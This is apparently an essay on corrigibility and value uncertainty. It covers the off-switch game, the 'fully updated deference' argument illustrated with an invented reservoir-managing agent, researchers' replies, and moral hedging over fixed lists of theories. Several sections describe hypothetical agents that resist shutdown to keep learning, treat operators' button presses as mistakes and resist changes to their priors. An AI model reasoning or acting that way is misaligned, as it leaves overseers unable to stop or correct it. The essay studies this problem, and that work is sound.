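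The difference is partly due to the kind of input. An order names an action, so a robot can follow it without knowing the reason. A push lasts only a moment, and the arm needs some idea of the objective to work out what the push implies for the rest of the path. A stop command, like an order, names an action. A robot that learns less from the command but carries on with its task is in effect ignoring it, as Carey's faulty robot did when it attributed the human's orders to random error.

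In the off-switch game, learning less can't give a robot a reason to defer if every hypothesis in its prior already makes the plan good. Its estimate of β could even make it less likely to defer, because a robot gains less by waiting for someone who seems erratic. If the designers fed the arm's estimate straight into the off-switch calculation, a correction that the robot's model couldn't explain would make it less willing to accept the next one. Bobu and colleagues avoid this by treating a low β as a sign that something is missing from the model. But β can be low either because the person is erratic or because the list of features is too short, and these explanations call for opposite responses.

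Lazarski and Fisac mention a third response, which is to do nothing. In their block-building game, the human could place a block far from the others, which makes no sense for either of the two shapes the robot considers. They exclude such moves from their analysis as very unlikely under every hypothesis, and remark that a robot that saw one would typically lose confidence and choose not to act. Their own algorithm doesn't make the robot stop, because it assumes a fixed level of human rationality. If a move is equally unlikely under both shapes, the robot keeps its prior and places its next block.

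Pausing would be an improvement, but it only helps when the human does something that looks strange. Suppose she wants a third shape, a straight column four blocks high. Two blocks are already stacked, and she adds another on top. That move also makes sense for one of the two shapes on the robot's list, the one that needs a block on top and a block at the side. The robot becomes almost certain that she wants that shape and puts its block at the side.

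## Three candidate utility functions, none of them right

An agent that can't make sense of a person could learn more before it acts. This seems safer than guessing, and the agent has a reason to be careful while it is still learning. But the prospect of learning more also gives it a reason to stay switched on. The Arbital article *Problem of fully updated deference* argues that an agent that has learned all it can from people has no further reason to defer to them. If the agent expects to reach that point, it may refuse to let them switch it off now.

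### An agent in charge of a reservoir

In Arbital's example, the agent thinks one of three utility functions, U₁, U₂ and U₃, is correct. (A utility function does the same job here as a reward function did earlier.) The humans' true utility function, V, is none of the three. All four are abstract in the article, so the case and numbers below are invented.

An agent runs a reservoir and gives a probability of one third to each of these:

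- U₁ values electricity, which takes water in winter;
- U₂ values crops, which take water in summer;
- U₃ values fish, which need a steady level all year.

People also live along the shore, and V includes keeping their houses dry. None of the three candidates accounts for the houses, and all of them favour filling the reservoir to the brim, which would flood the shore. The best attainable result is worth 1 on each function.

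If the agent picks one candidate and acts on it, its expected utility is 1/3, because the result is worth 1 if the guess is right and 0 if it is wrong. Dividing the water among the three uses is worth 0.5 under each candidate, because the first water released in a season does the most good. If the agent lets the humans switch it off and run the reservoir themselves, its expected utility is 0.7, because it believes they know which candidate is correct and would pursue it fairly well, though less efficiently than it could.

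With only these options, the agent defers. In general it prefers human control to its best compromise if

Σ pᵢ · Uᵢ(c) < Σ pᵢ · Uᵢ(vᵢ)

Here pᵢ is the probability of candidate i, c is the compromise, and vᵢ is what the humans would bring about if candidate i were correct. The agent can consider humans poor optimisers and still defer to them, because they would act to suit whichever candidate is correct, while the compromise isn't tailored to any of them. This argument requires the candidates to conflict. If the only two possibilities were paperclips and staples, Arbital notes, filling half the universe with each would probably beat anything that people would plausibly do. A realistic prior would cover far more than three candidates, which strengthens the case for human control.

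Arbital then adds another option, in which the agent avoids shutdown, gathers as much evidence as possible about what the humans want, and acts on the result. Suppose the agent expects to identify the correct candidate with probability 0.97 and to lose 0.02 utility from the delay. The new option is then worth 0.95, and the agent no longer defers.

| | Value by the agent's estimate | Value on V |
|---|---|---|
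| **Act on one guess** | 0.33 | −10 |
| **Compromise** | 0.50 | −10 |
| **Let the humans take over** | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| **Avoid shutdown, observe, then act** | 0.95 | −10 |

In the last column, the best attainable result for V is 1 and a flooded shore is −10. Human control is the only acceptable option on that scale, and the agent would have chosen it if it had been unable to learn by itself.

The off-switch game leaves this option out. Once the agent has it, the argument from free information also favours staying on.

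Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) retells the argument with an agent that wants to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour but isn't sure which colour that is. The humans point out that if it lets them switch it off, whatever they make will at least be the right colour. The agent asks them what their favourite colour is, then carries on with its plan.

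### What the agent learns from the button

Suppose the agent has come to assign a probability of 90 per cent to U₁ and 5 per cent to each of U₂ and U₃. It starts releasing water for winter electricity, and the operators rush to switch it off. The agent's model gives this reaction a probability of 0.01 if U₁ is correct and 0.5 if either of the others is. By Bayes' rule, U₁ falls to about 15 per cent, and U₂ and U₃ rise to about 42 per cent each.

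The operators were running because the water had reached people's doorsteps. None of the agent's hypotheses can account for that, so all the probability that U₁ loses goes to the crop and fish hypotheses. In Arbital's original five-option version, the agent would defer after such a press. When it has the option of observing first, it treats the press as just more evidence about which of the three utility functions to pursue.

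An earlier press might have even less effect. While the agent is only filling the reservoir and watching, it is doing what all three candidates recommend. Under each of them, staying on is better than shutdown by about 0.25, so pressing the button would be a mistake. If the operator is equally likely to make that mistake under all three, the press leaves the candidates' probabilities unchanged, just as Carey's faulty robot learned nothing from orders.

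The agent is very unsure which utility function is correct but certain that its plan is good, so it has no more incentive to wait for a human decision than the off-switch robot with a one-sided prior.

Stuart Russell defended the off-switch result in an exchange that Astral Codex Ten published. He argued that the agent would announce its plan and leave the switch alone unless it was already certain what the human would decide. Here the plan is to "do nothing, keep observing", and he saw no problem with it if that is guaranteed to be harmless. He thought the argument for resisting stops working once the plan might do harm. But this depends on whether the agent can represent the harm. The water keeps rising on the people on the shore while the agent observes, and none of its three candidate utility functions counts that as harm.

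### Uncertainty that the agent can't resolve

Designers might try to remove the agent's incentive to observe by making it believe it can never learn which candidate is correct. Arbital argues that this also undermines the agent's reason to defer. Human control was worth 0.7 only because the humans would act differently depending on which candidate was correct, and an agent watching them can learn from that difference.

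Perhaps the humans' behaviour is uninformative because it is fairly good under every remaining candidate. If so, a more capable agent can probably find a course of action that is better under all of them.

Or the correct candidate might have no connection with anything the humans do. Suppose the operators would release the water in summer in any case. Human control is then worth 0.7 if U₂ is correct and nothing otherwise, which averages 0.23. The agent prefers its own compromise at 0.5. Once it has learned all it can, it maximises

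U_avg = Σ P(i) · Uᵢ

where P(i) is the probability that candidate i still has. These probabilities no longer change, so the average is a single fixed utility function, and the agent behaves like one that never had any uncertainty.

In *Utility uncertainty vs. expected information gain*, michaelcohen (2023) points out that entropy, the usual measure of uncertainty, is the same whether or not an agent can learn which utility function is correct. With three equally likely candidates, it is ln 3, or about 1.10, in both cases. He suggests measuring how much the agent expects to learn instead, using the expected KL divergence of its future beliefs from its present ones. This is 1.10 if the agent expects to find out for certain which candidate is correct, and zero if it expects to learn nothing. He thinks intuitions about cautious uncertain agents are really about agents that expect to learn.

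How much an agent expects to learn is a better guide to how cautious it will be, but it doesn't ensure that the agent will defer to its operators. The agent that avoids shutdown and watches the operators expects to learn a lot. It may well wait to release any water until it knows more, and still prevent anyone from switching it off.

### Resisting before the learning is done

The agent calculated the 0.95 at the outset, when each candidate still had a probability of one third, and didn't need to know which would win. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the co-founder of MIRI, made this point in reply to Russell. He argued that an agent stops exploring when it expects no more useful evidence, which can happen well before it is certain, and that it "will act to defend itself now" if it foresees that moment.

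Arbital states the conclusion more strongly. If outsiders can predict that the agent will end up wanting to act without human interference, a sufficiently intelligent agent can predict it too, and will behave as though it had already updated. This holds only for conclusions on which all the agent's possible future beliefs agree. A Bayesian agent can't predict which way its beliefs will move on average, because any expected shift would already be part of its current beliefs. Before it has watched the operators, it can't act as though it knew that crops were the answer. The agent waits to release the water because the three candidates disagree about when to do so, but it protects itself from the start because they all agree that the agent should still be running when the time comes.

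The problem also affects attempts to repair the prior. Suppose the designers notice the houses and want to add a fourth candidate that includes them. The agent evaluates this change using its current three candidates, none of which gives it a reason to care about houses. A future version that lowered the water would do worse under all three. Arbital concludes that the agent has the same incentive to resist a change to its prior as an agent with a fixed utility function has to resist a change to that function.

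Uncertainty may still be needed. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) argues that, under Bayesian reasoning and expected utility maximisation, a system must represent uncertainty in order to defer to humans. According to Arbital, uncertainty is necessary but not enough. The agent would have to infer from people's attempts to stop it that acting on even its fully updated beliefs would be worse than leaving them in charge. It is hard to see why an agent that could infer this wouldn't correct its beliefs and carry on.

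Arbital compares this to Death in Damascus, a puzzle from decision theory. Death, an excellent predictor, tells you that you will die whether you stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo, because whichever you choose will be wrong. An agent with similar beliefs about its own reasoning might choose shutdown as the only way out. Arbital leaves open whether any decision theory can make this work.

### If the true function is in the prior

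Ivan Vendrov, who wrote a reply to the Arbital argument, reported that almost none of the alignment researchers he knew considered uncertainty about utility a promising approach, and that they most often cited fully updated deference as the reason. He thinks this reason is weak because the example gives V a probability of zero, and any advocate of the approach would agree that V needs a positive one. A prior broad enough to include V is easy to describe, and although it may be intractable to build an agent that can reason with such a prior, Vendrov treats that as a separate problem.

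Suppose the reservoir agent has V as a fourth candidate, with a prior probability of 1 per cent. It estimates that filling the reservoir is worth about 0.84, so it starts. The operators then reach for the switch. Under the first three candidates they would do this only by mistake, with a probability of 1 per cent, while under V they would do it 90 per cent of the time. The probability of V rises to about 48 per cent, the estimated value of filling the reservoir falls to −4.3, and the agent lowers the water level.

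The agent still may not let the operators switch it off. Once it has learned V, it might expect to score 0.95 on V by running the reservoir itself and keeping the houses dry, while the operators would score 0.7. Vendrov asks whether the agent is right. If it is, shutting it down would be bad by the humans' own standard. If it isn't, the problem lies in whatever produced its false belief.

A bug could cause the error, but bugs threaten almost every approach to alignment. Vendrov is more concerned that developers may select systems for their ability to get things done more than for the accuracy of their beliefs, and that a developer who insists on accuracy may fall behind. He therefore divides fully updated deference into the problem of a misspecified prior and the problem of the competitive disadvantage that comes from keeping a system's beliefs true and well calibrated.

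Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, reaches a similar view but starts from a theorem by the philosopher Elliott Thornley about agents that can influence their own shutdown buttons. A request to shut down is a credible sign that carrying on could be catastrophic, so an agent should take that possibility more seriously when it receives one. To resist, it would have to be badly confused about human preferences, or largely indifferent to them, even after people had stated them emphatically. Thorstad says anyone who expects this has to argue for it.

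The agent that assigns V a probability of 1 per cent responds to the request much as Thorstad describes, but the agent that assigns it zero does not, however emphatic the operators are. Arbital's example shows what that kind of confusion would look like, but it isn't evidence of how likely the confusion is, because its three candidate utility functions were chosen to leave out V.

### Wanting a way out

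Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, replied to Vendrov that many people working on the problem expect misspecification, so they don't want to set it aside. Uncertainty about utility doesn't make an agent correctable once it has used all the evidence, so designers still need a learning procedure that gives the right answer in the limit of unlimited data. Many researchers doubt they will find one, and became interested in corrigibility because it might offer an "out", a way to stop a system whose learning had gone wrong. Christiano thinks fully updated deference is a good argument that uncertainty doesn't provide such a way out.

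He allows for some optimism, since the limit might be a long way off or the other difficulties of value learning might be manageable. He also thinks an agent might learn to be corrigible while learning narrower things that people want. But he doubts that uncertainty helps against the worst outcomes, because people obviously don't want an AI to kill everyone, and an AI that was realistically uncertain about their preferences would have little doubt about that one.

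Christiano also reports a discussion with Russell who, as Christiano understood it, accepts that inferring human values may be hard in the limit but thinks that cognitive science might keep pace with AI. If it did, there would always be a prior good enough that people would be happy to let current systems act on their best guess. Christiano finds this mostly plausible for a brief transitional period, or if AI systems do much of the cognitive science.

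Russell's remarks to Astral Codex Ten fit that account. He objected that the MIRI argument works only if the prior gives zero probability to everything except, in effect, three colours of paperclip. He added that if the prior left out the true function U\* but included a U′ that was "0.1% different", people would still get at least 99.9 per cent of the attainable value, probably far more than they could achieve unaided. Yudkowsky replied that any learning rule anybody knows how to state would produce a result so far from human values that maximising it would destroy everything people care about.

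Russell measures "0.1% different" by what people get when the agent maximises U′, and on that measure his conclusion follows. But a function can also be close to V by agreeing with it in nearly every situation, like the paper-sorting robot's hypothesis that overlooked legal documents. A function that omits only the houses would be close in this second sense, yet the result of maximising it would still be worth −10 to the operators. Neither Russell's remark nor Yudkowsky's reply settles whether a practical prior would contain a function that is close to V in Russell's sense.

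### Rohin Shah's objection

In a comment on michaelcohen's post, AI safety researcher Rohin Shah gives two reasons for rejecting the approach for very capable systems. It seems hard to him to construct a prior that is guaranteed to give the truth more than a trivial probability, which he takes to be Carey's point. He also calls the likelihood arbitrary, since it isn't a fact about the world that the agent could look up. He doesn't rely on fully updated deference, which he doesn't find "very compelling".

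*Reward functions and updating assumptions can hide a multitude of sins* likewise says that an agent needs "bridging assumptions" to get from what people do to what they prefer. *Am I understanding the problem of fully updated deference correctly?* contrasts these assumptions with ordinary knowledge about people, which even a permanently misaligned agent would want, if only to fool them. An alien species would presumably arrive at the same rules of Bayesian updating, but it would design a different procedure for extracting values from the facts.

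This objection shows that giving V a positive probability isn't sufficient. Suppose the agent with 1 per cent on V models people as panicking at the sight of high water, whether or not it threatens anything they value. It then expects the operators to reach for the switch 90 per cent of the time under all four candidates. When they do, the probability of V stays at 1 per cent and filling the reservoir is still worth 0.84, so the agent fills it and floods the shore. Vendrov largely accepts the objection. He agrees with Shah that the approach moves the difficulty of alignment into the prior and the likelihood, and isn't sure whether that counts as progress.

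Shah disagrees with Arbital about what would follow if both were right. The agent would still prevent people from shutting it down, but he thinks that would be fine because the system would be "aligned but not corrigible". He also doesn't require the agent to learn everything. When michaelcohen suggested that it might have to be able to identify the best policy, Shah replied that a household robot needn't find the optimal cleaning schedule as long as it cleans fairly regularly.

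### Correct learning and false confidence

An agent can lose its reason to defer because it has learned what people want, or because it has become confident of something false. The Arbital argument shows that uncertainty alone won't preserve deference in either case if the agent can learn well enough without human control. The claim that this loss is harmful depends on a separate premise, that the final utility function will be far from V, which Arbital supports mainly by observing that nobody had yet proposed a rule that reliably leads to V.

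Vendrov is right that correct learning makes the refusal much less alarming, and the reservoir example shows roughly how much depends on that learning being correct. Switching the agent off leaves the humans 0.25 worse off if it has learned V, but failing to switch it off leaves them 10.7 worse off if V was never in its prior. Let r be the probability that V is missing. An agent that refuses to defer is then worth 0.95 − 10.95r to the humans, compared with 0.7 from running the reservoir themselves, so they should want a working switch unless r is below about 2.3 per cent. This is why Christiano's researchers aren't reassured when someone simply assumes there is no misspecification.

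Suppose the errors are as mild as Russell hopes, so that an agent without V in its prior would still achieve 0.5 on V. The humans would then do better to let it continue, even if they thought there was a 55 per cent chance that V was missing.

The operators can't learn r from the agent, because in both cases it reports high confidence in one utility function, predicts that shutdown would make things worse by about 0.25, and treats their attempt to stop it as a mistake.

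## An agent that hedges across a fixed list of moral theories

The reservoir agent was unsure which of three utility functions people had. A machine can also be unsure which moral theory is correct. Designers who don't want to settle that question themselves can give the machine a list of theories with a probability for each, and the list is then the support of its prior. If no theory on the list counts some consideration, the machine gives that consideration no weight, just as the reservoir agent gave none to the houses on the shore.

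Tarsney (2017), in *Rationality and Moral Risk*, defines moral uncertainty as uncertainty about basic moral principles rather than about facts. Someone who doesn't know whether beauty has value in itself is morally uncertain, while a doctor who doesn't know whether a drug works is uncertain about a fact. Tarsney thinks people should often be morally uncertain, because thoughtful people have disagreed about fundamental questions for centuries and the number of theories with active defenders is still growing. Many past societies accepted slavery and left unwanted infants to die, and Tarsney expects our descendants will likewise find many of our moral beliefs absurd, probably including some that even the most reflective people alive would never guess.

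If he is right, any list of theories drawn up today is probably incomplete. Tarsney is also sympathetic to the view that a rational person gives every moral claim some probability above zero, unless logic alone rules it out. A machine with a fixed list can't do this for theories that aren't on the list.

### Rules for acting on several theories at once

The philosophers William MacAskill, Krister Bykvist and Toby Ord explain and defend the standard rule, which is older than their work together, in the 2020 book *Moral Uncertainty*. Szabo and Modgil (2025), in *Accounting for Context*, set out a formal version. Each theory t gives every option a a number t(a), its choiceworthiness. The agent has a credence c(t) in each theory, which is always above zero, and the credences add up to one. It then chooses the option with the highest expected choiceworthiness:

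EC(a) = Σ c(t) · t(a), with the sum over all theories t on the list

A reward-uncertain agent does the same calculation with reward functions in place of theories. The formula requires a scale shared by all the theories, and many philosophers doubt that one exists. The theories don't have to be about consequences, because choiceworthiness can measure the strength of any kind of moral reason.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* uses an example from Frank Jackson to show why stakes matter as well as probabilities. Jill, a doctor, can give a patient with a minor skin complaint one of three drugs. Drug A will relieve the complaint without curing it. One of drugs B and C will cure it and the other will kill him, and she can't tell which is which. If partial relief is worth 90, a cure 100 and death −100, drug A has an expected value of 90 and the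 other two have 0 each. Jill should prescribe drug A, although she knows it isn't the best drug for him.

Jill is uncertain about facts, but advocates of moral hedging apply similar reasoning to uncertainty about moral theories. Tarsney argues that it is at least sometimes irrational not to hedge. Some of his opponents think an agent should simply follow the theory it finds most probable. This rule needs no common scale, but it ignores how much is at stake under the other theories. If two theories are nearly tied, a tiny change in credence can also reverse the agent's behaviour. Other opponents think an agent's moral beliefs have no bearing on what it ought to do.

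Another approach, the moral parliament, treats the choice as a negotiation. Each theory has delegates in proportion to its credence, and the delegates bargain and vote. A theory's delegates can concede a question that matters little under that theory in return for support on one that matters a lot. The result depends on the voting rule and on what happens if the delegates fail to agree.

### Four ways to feed a region

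Suppose a machine plans food production for a region. Every plan has an effect x on people alive now, an effect y on future people and an effect k on farm animals. Theory 1 counts only x, theory 2 counts only y, and theory 3 takes the average of the two. None of them counts k. The machine has a credence of one third in each theory and can choose from four plans, with invented numbers:

| Plan | (x, y, k) | Theory 1 | Theory 2 | Theory 3 | Expected choiceworthiness |
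|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | (10, 0, 0) | 10 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| **B** | (0, 10, 0) | 0 | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| **C** | (8, 8, −100) | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| **D** | (5, 5, 0) | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The machine chooses C, a system of factory farms. Its moral uncertainty gives it no reason to hesitate, because C is worth 8 under every theory on its list. Plan A looks much riskier, since its value could be anything from 0 to 10.

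Adjusting the credences makes little difference. Let w be the total weight on x, which is the credence in theory 1 plus half the credence in theory 3. Plan A is worth 10w, plan B is worth 10(1 − w) and plan C is still worth 8, so the machine chooses C whenever w is between 0.2 and 0.8.

A machine that follows only the most probable theory avoids harming the animals by luck. If theory 1 is slightly more probable than the others, the machine chooses A, which does them no harm, but if theory 3 is, it chooses C. Even a machine that follows theory 1 would harm the animals if the options included a plan worth (11, 0, −100).

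A parliament would probably settle on C too. Suppose D goes ahead if the delegates can't agree. Delegates for theory 2 would lose 5 under plan A, and delegates for theory 1 would lose 5 under plan B, but C is better than D by 3 for every delegate.

Now add a fourth theory that counts only k, on the same scale as the others. Give it a credence of q and let the original three share the rest equally. The expected choiceworthiness of each plan is then:

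- C: 8(1 − q) − 100q = 8 − 108q
- A, B and D: 5(1 − q) = 5 − 5q

Plan C is no longer the best once 103q is greater than 3, or q is above about 2.9 per cent. When q is 5 per cent, C is worth 2.6 and the other plans are worth 4.75.

A machine that follows the most probable theory would be much slower to protect the animals. With 40 per cent credence in theory 3 and 30 per cent in the new theory, it would still choose C. Hedging therefore strongly protects considerations on the list, even those from a theory the machine finds very unlikely. This sensitivity can also be a fault. Szabo and Modgil note that maximising expected choiceworthiness is prone to "fanaticism", in which a theory with low credence has an outsized influence on the decision.

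### When every theory agrees

No choice of credences can make up for a consideration that is missing from the whole list. To see why, take any two options that differ only in k, such as plan C and a version of it without the suffering, (8, 8, 0). Each listed theory t ignores k, so it gives both options the same score. Multiplying equal scores by the same credences and adding them up gives equal totals:

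Σ c(t) · t(8, 8, −100) = Σ c(t) · t(8, 8, 0)

The machine is therefore indifferent between the two options, and would choose the one with the suffering if it were very slightly better for people. Like averaging, any rule that uses only the credences and the theories' scores has the same inputs for both options, so it can't use k to distinguish them.

Every theory gives C a score of 8 and D a score of 5. Under the weak Pareto principle, an agent should rank one option above another if every theory does, so any rule that satisfies the principle must rank C above D. Maximising expected choiceworthiness and following the most probable theory both satisfy it. Delegates in a parliament who voted for D over C would be acting against the theories they represent.

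Szabo and Modgil show that an agent can reasonably violate the principle if its credence in a theory varies with the action it is evaluating. They imagine FROBO, a firefighting robot in a burning hospital in a country under blockade. It has time to deal with only one of two rooms. The left room contains scarce insulin that could save many diabetics if the blockade lasts, and the right room contains an unconscious patient. FROBO can't predict well how long the blockade will last, so it should put less trust in any evaluation that depends on that prediction.

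FROBO's list contains two theories. Act utilitarianism calculates the consequences of each action. Two-level utilitarianism follows a rule where it has one and calculates otherwise. Here its rule is to save lives wherever possible, which FROBO can apply directly to the patient. FROBO multiplies its initial credences by a reliability factor, which is 0.1 for evaluations that rest on calculation and 1 for the one that rests on the rule. It then rescales the results to add up to one for each room:

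| | Left room: score | Left room: credence | Right room: score | Right room: credence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Act utilitarianism** | 1 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.13 |
| **Two-level utilitarianism** | 4 | 0.40 | 3 | 0.87 |
| **Expected choiceworthiness** | 2.2 | | 2.61 | |

FROBO goes to the right room, although both theories favour the left. Szabo and Modgil compare this to Simpson's paradox, in which a trend that holds in every subgroup reverses in the combined data. They think that choosing against both theories in this way isn't necessarily a fault.

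The same device wouldn't save the animals from plan C. It can't put D above C, because every theory scores C at 8 and D at 5, so their averages are 8 and 5 whatever the weights. It could put A above C, because A scores 10 under theory 1, but only if the machine had more confidence in theory 1's evaluation of A, which has nothing to do with animals.

Rescaling also hides problems that all the listed theories share. In the left room, both of FROBO's evaluations depend on a bad forecast, and both credences shrink by a factor of ten. After rescaling, the credences return to 0.6 and 0.4, as if both evaluations were sound. Normalizing a Bayesian posterior likewise hides a poor fit shared by all its hypotheses.

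### When leaving something out does harm

An incomplete list often does no harm. If the four plans all had the same effect on farm animals, a theory that valued animals would add the same amount to each score. An omission is also harmless if whatever is best for people is also best for animals. It does harm when the machine can gain on the listed considerations by giving up something that isn't listed, and is capable enough to find those trades.

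*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) analyses this in a world described by several attributes. People want more of each attribute, but resources are limited, and each attribute has a minimum. A robot maximises a proxy, an objective that rises with some of the attributes and ignores the others. The first theorem is that if the world settles into a final state, every ignored attribute ends up at its minimum. If one were higher, the robot could increase its score by reducing that attribute slightly and using the freed resources to raise one in the proxy.

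Expected choiceworthiness is a proxy of this kind if it rises with x and y and ignores k. Hedging helps by adding attributes to the proxy. With enough options, a machine that followed theory 1 alone would drive both y and k to their limits, whereas a hedging machine has a reason to protect y. Plan A looked safe for the animals only because the machine had so few options.

One of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's examples is a recommendation system with four attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The total value is their sum, and their squares can add up to at most 100. The designers can't easily measure the last two, so the system optimises only revenue and engagement. Suppose it starts with invented levels of 1, 1, 7 and 7, for a total of 16, and no attribute can fall below zero. As the system shifts resources to revenue and engagement,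 the total rises to 20, with all four levels at 5. Anyone who checked the system at that point would have concluded that the proxy was working well. The total then falls to about 14.1, by which time diversity and well-being are both at zero.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also give a condition under which the loss is unlimited. Roughly, pushing the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either infeasible or undesirable. If some ignored attribute can also fall far enough, optimising any fixed, incomplete proxy eventually takes the total value below any given level.

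Neth points out in *Against Proxy Optimization* that it matters a great deal whether an ignored attribute can fall that far. Suppose that value is happiness plus beauty, x + y, that neither can be negative, and that resources limit them to 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20. A planner who maximises happiness alone ends up with x at about 4.25 and no beauty. Total value falls from 6 to 4.25 if the world started at (3, 3), but rises from 4 to 4.25 if it started at (2, 2). Neth also objects that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's condition excludes any measure of value with a worst possible level, although proxies can fail under those measures too.

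He proposes a condition called Actual Balance, which holds when some ignored feature is currently above its minimum and every feasible state with that feature at its minimum is worse than the present. When the condition holds, optimisation eventually leaves people worse off than doing nothing. Designers working from a list of moral theories could ask whether anything missing from the list is going tolerably well now and whether losing it would outweigh any gain elsewhere. But they can ask this only about considerations they have thought of.

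In another of Neth's examples, an incomplete proxy does no harm. True value is x + 2y, the proxy includes only y, and x + y can't exceed 5. A unit of resources always adds more true value when spent on y, so maximising y also maximises true value.

These results describe the eventual outcome of optimisation, and Neth stresses that they don't show how soon the damage appears. When an agent chooses among just four plans, the damage can appear with its first choice.

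Completing the list wouldn't rule out a bad result. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that value every attribute people value but may trade them off differently. In one example, a restaurant agent values both the number of meals it serves and its customers' satisfaction, but can still give up satisfaction completely to serve more meals. The relevant states are those on the Pareto frontier, where no attribute can rise without another falling. Cross and colleagues prove that, if the feasible states are bounded, some agent of this kind will reach a result worth no more than a given level to people if and only if some state on the frontier is worth that little to them.

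Plan C is on the frontier of the four food plans. If the theory that counts animals is on the list with a credence of 2 per cent, the machine still chooses C, which scores 5.84 while the others score 4.9. If the correct theory adds x, y and k, however, plan C is worth −84 and each of the other plans is worth 10. The machine has then picked by far the worst plan, even though its list includes every consideration.

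A machine can also agree with people about nearly everything and still choose badly. In another of Cross and colleagues' examples, an agent controls two railway switches. It values three of the four settings exactly as people do, but gives the highest value to the fourth, which makes two trains collide. Similarly, the food planner without a theory for animals correctly ranks A, B and D as equally good and is wrong only about C. Cross and colleagues caution that they have shown only that such value functions exist, and they leave open how often training would produce them.

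### Where implemented systems get their lists

Most work on moral uncertainty in machines is about how to combine theories, with less attention to which theories are on the list. Szabo and Modgil cite Bogosian (2017), *Implementation of Moral Uncertainty in Intelligent Machines*, and Ecoffet and Lehman (2021), *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, among the works that use moral uncertainty to combine the values of different groups in society. Kolker, Dennis and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning*, describe Ecoffet and Lehman's system as a form of voting. Only theories on the list get votes. Each has a credence and a limited voting budget, and the system learns how to use the budget at each step to express that theory's preferences.

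Szabo and Modgil use deontology, which judges actions by rules and duties, and versions of utilitarianism. They treat the credence in each theory as the share of people who favour it. Their paper contains proofs and worked examples but no experiments. In the first FROBO example, the robot weighs utilitarianism against deontology and chooses the patient over the insulin, by 1.2 to 0.2, after lowering its credence in the utilitarian forecast. It would have made the same choice with its original credences, by 1.2 to 0.6. The adjustment changes the choice in the later example with two-level utilitarianism, where FROBO would otherwise have gone to the left room.

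Taking credences from public opinion is a reasonable way to handle disagreement among the people surveyed, but it works less well when most of them overlook a consideration. An agent that took its credences from a survey of citizens in a slave-owning society might have given the interests of slaves very little weight, or none.

Kolker and colleagues leave the choice of theories to the stakeholders who have to approve a system, such as its owners, regulators or the people it affects. The stakeholders rank the theories instead of giving them credences, and equal ranks mean they are unsure or have no preference. The planner then looks for the policy that is easiest to defend in hindsight. An outcome counts against a policy if, under some listed theory, another policy led to a better outcome and was also the better choice in advance. A policy's "non-acceptability" is the total of these objections,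 weighted by the probability of each outcome. If no policy scores zero, the case is a moral dilemma, and the planner picks the policy with the lowest score.

They tested the planner on a problem from the philosophical literature. Hal, a diabetic, has lost his insulin through no fault of his own, and his next delivery is 200 minutes away. In every ten minutes without insulin he has a 60 per cent chance of dying. His neighbour Carla has some, but taking it would be theft, and she would then have a 10 per cent chance of dying in every ten minutes without it. Kolker and colleagues ran the planner with different theories and rankings, including these:

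| Listed theories and their ranks | What Hal does | Non-acceptability |
|---|---|---|
| **Hal's welfare and Carla's welfare, ranked equally** | Steals the insulin | 0.109 |
| **Hal's welfare ranked above Carla's** | Steals the insulin | 0 |
| **Carla's welfare ranked above Hal's** | Waits at home | 0 |
| **Both, and an absolute ban on stealing, ranked equally** | Steals the insulin | 0.237 |

The experiment shows that the planner responds sensibly when stakeholders change the ranking or add a theory. All the configurations use considerations that the researchers had already identified, so the experiment doesn't test what happens when the stakeholders miss one.

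The planner's method makes such a gap hard to notice. Before it counts any objections, it discards every policy that another policy beats on at least one listed consideration and matches on all the others. Given the four food plans and the original three theories, it would discard D because C beats it in this way. If the theories had equal ranks, C would then face two objections, one from theory 1 in favour of A and one from theory 2 in favour of B. Plans A and B would face three each, so the planner would choose C.

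The non-acceptability score would also not reveal a missing theory. If Hal's welfare were the only item on the list, no other policy would have looked better in advance than stealing, so the score for stealing would be zero. The planner reports a dilemma when Carla's welfare is ranked equally with Hal's, but if her welfare were left out, it would recommend the same theft and report no dilemma.

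## Which results carry over from reward learning to moral hedging

Some results about reward learning depend on observations that help reveal the true objective, while others hold without any evidence. A robot can learn whether Maria prefers tea by watching her fill the kettle. In moral hedging, a machine has no obvious equivalent for learning whether stealing insulin is wrong, because a theft looks the same whether or not it is wrong.

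A prior of zero has the same effect in moral hedging as in reward learning, so no argument, intuition or survey can raise the credence of a moral theory that the designers left out. Designers can list more than the named theories. *Why Maximize Expected Choice-Worthiness?* points out that the items on the list can be single considerations, such as whether killing is equivalent to letting die. Ten yes-or-no questions of this kind give 1,024 combinations, many of which no philosopher has defended. But if none of the ten questions is about whether animals matter, no combination gives animals any weight.

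The harm from an omission also carries over, since it comes from how the machine chooses and not from how it learns.

### Can a moral theory predict anything?

Credence can concentrate on one moral theory only if each theory assigns a probability to what the machine observes. Utilitarianism is a claim about what people ought to do, and it assigns no probability to their doing it. If an observation is equally likely under every theory, the credences don't change.

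One way to get a likelihood is to treat people's moral judgements as data. Beckstead (2013), in *On the overwhelming importance of shaping the far future*, compares moral theorising to fitting a curve through points. *A summary of Nicholas Beckstead's writing on Bayesian Ethics* explains that the noisy points are intuitions and the curves are theories. Suppose two theories disagree about ten cases, and people's judgements match the first theory in seven and the second in three. If people judge correctly 80 per cent of the time, the evidence favours the first theory by 4⁴, or 256 to 1. If they judge correctly only 60 per cent of the time, the ratio falls to about 5 to 1, and the prior matters much more.

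This calculation assumes that the ten judgements go wrong independently. If one bias influenced all of them, they provide much weaker evidence than ten independent judgements would. Beckstead considers such correlated errors widespread and hard to correct for. He recommends trusting intuitions less, especially those that fit the pattern of a known bias, and judging a theory by whole classes of cases instead of a few counterexamples.

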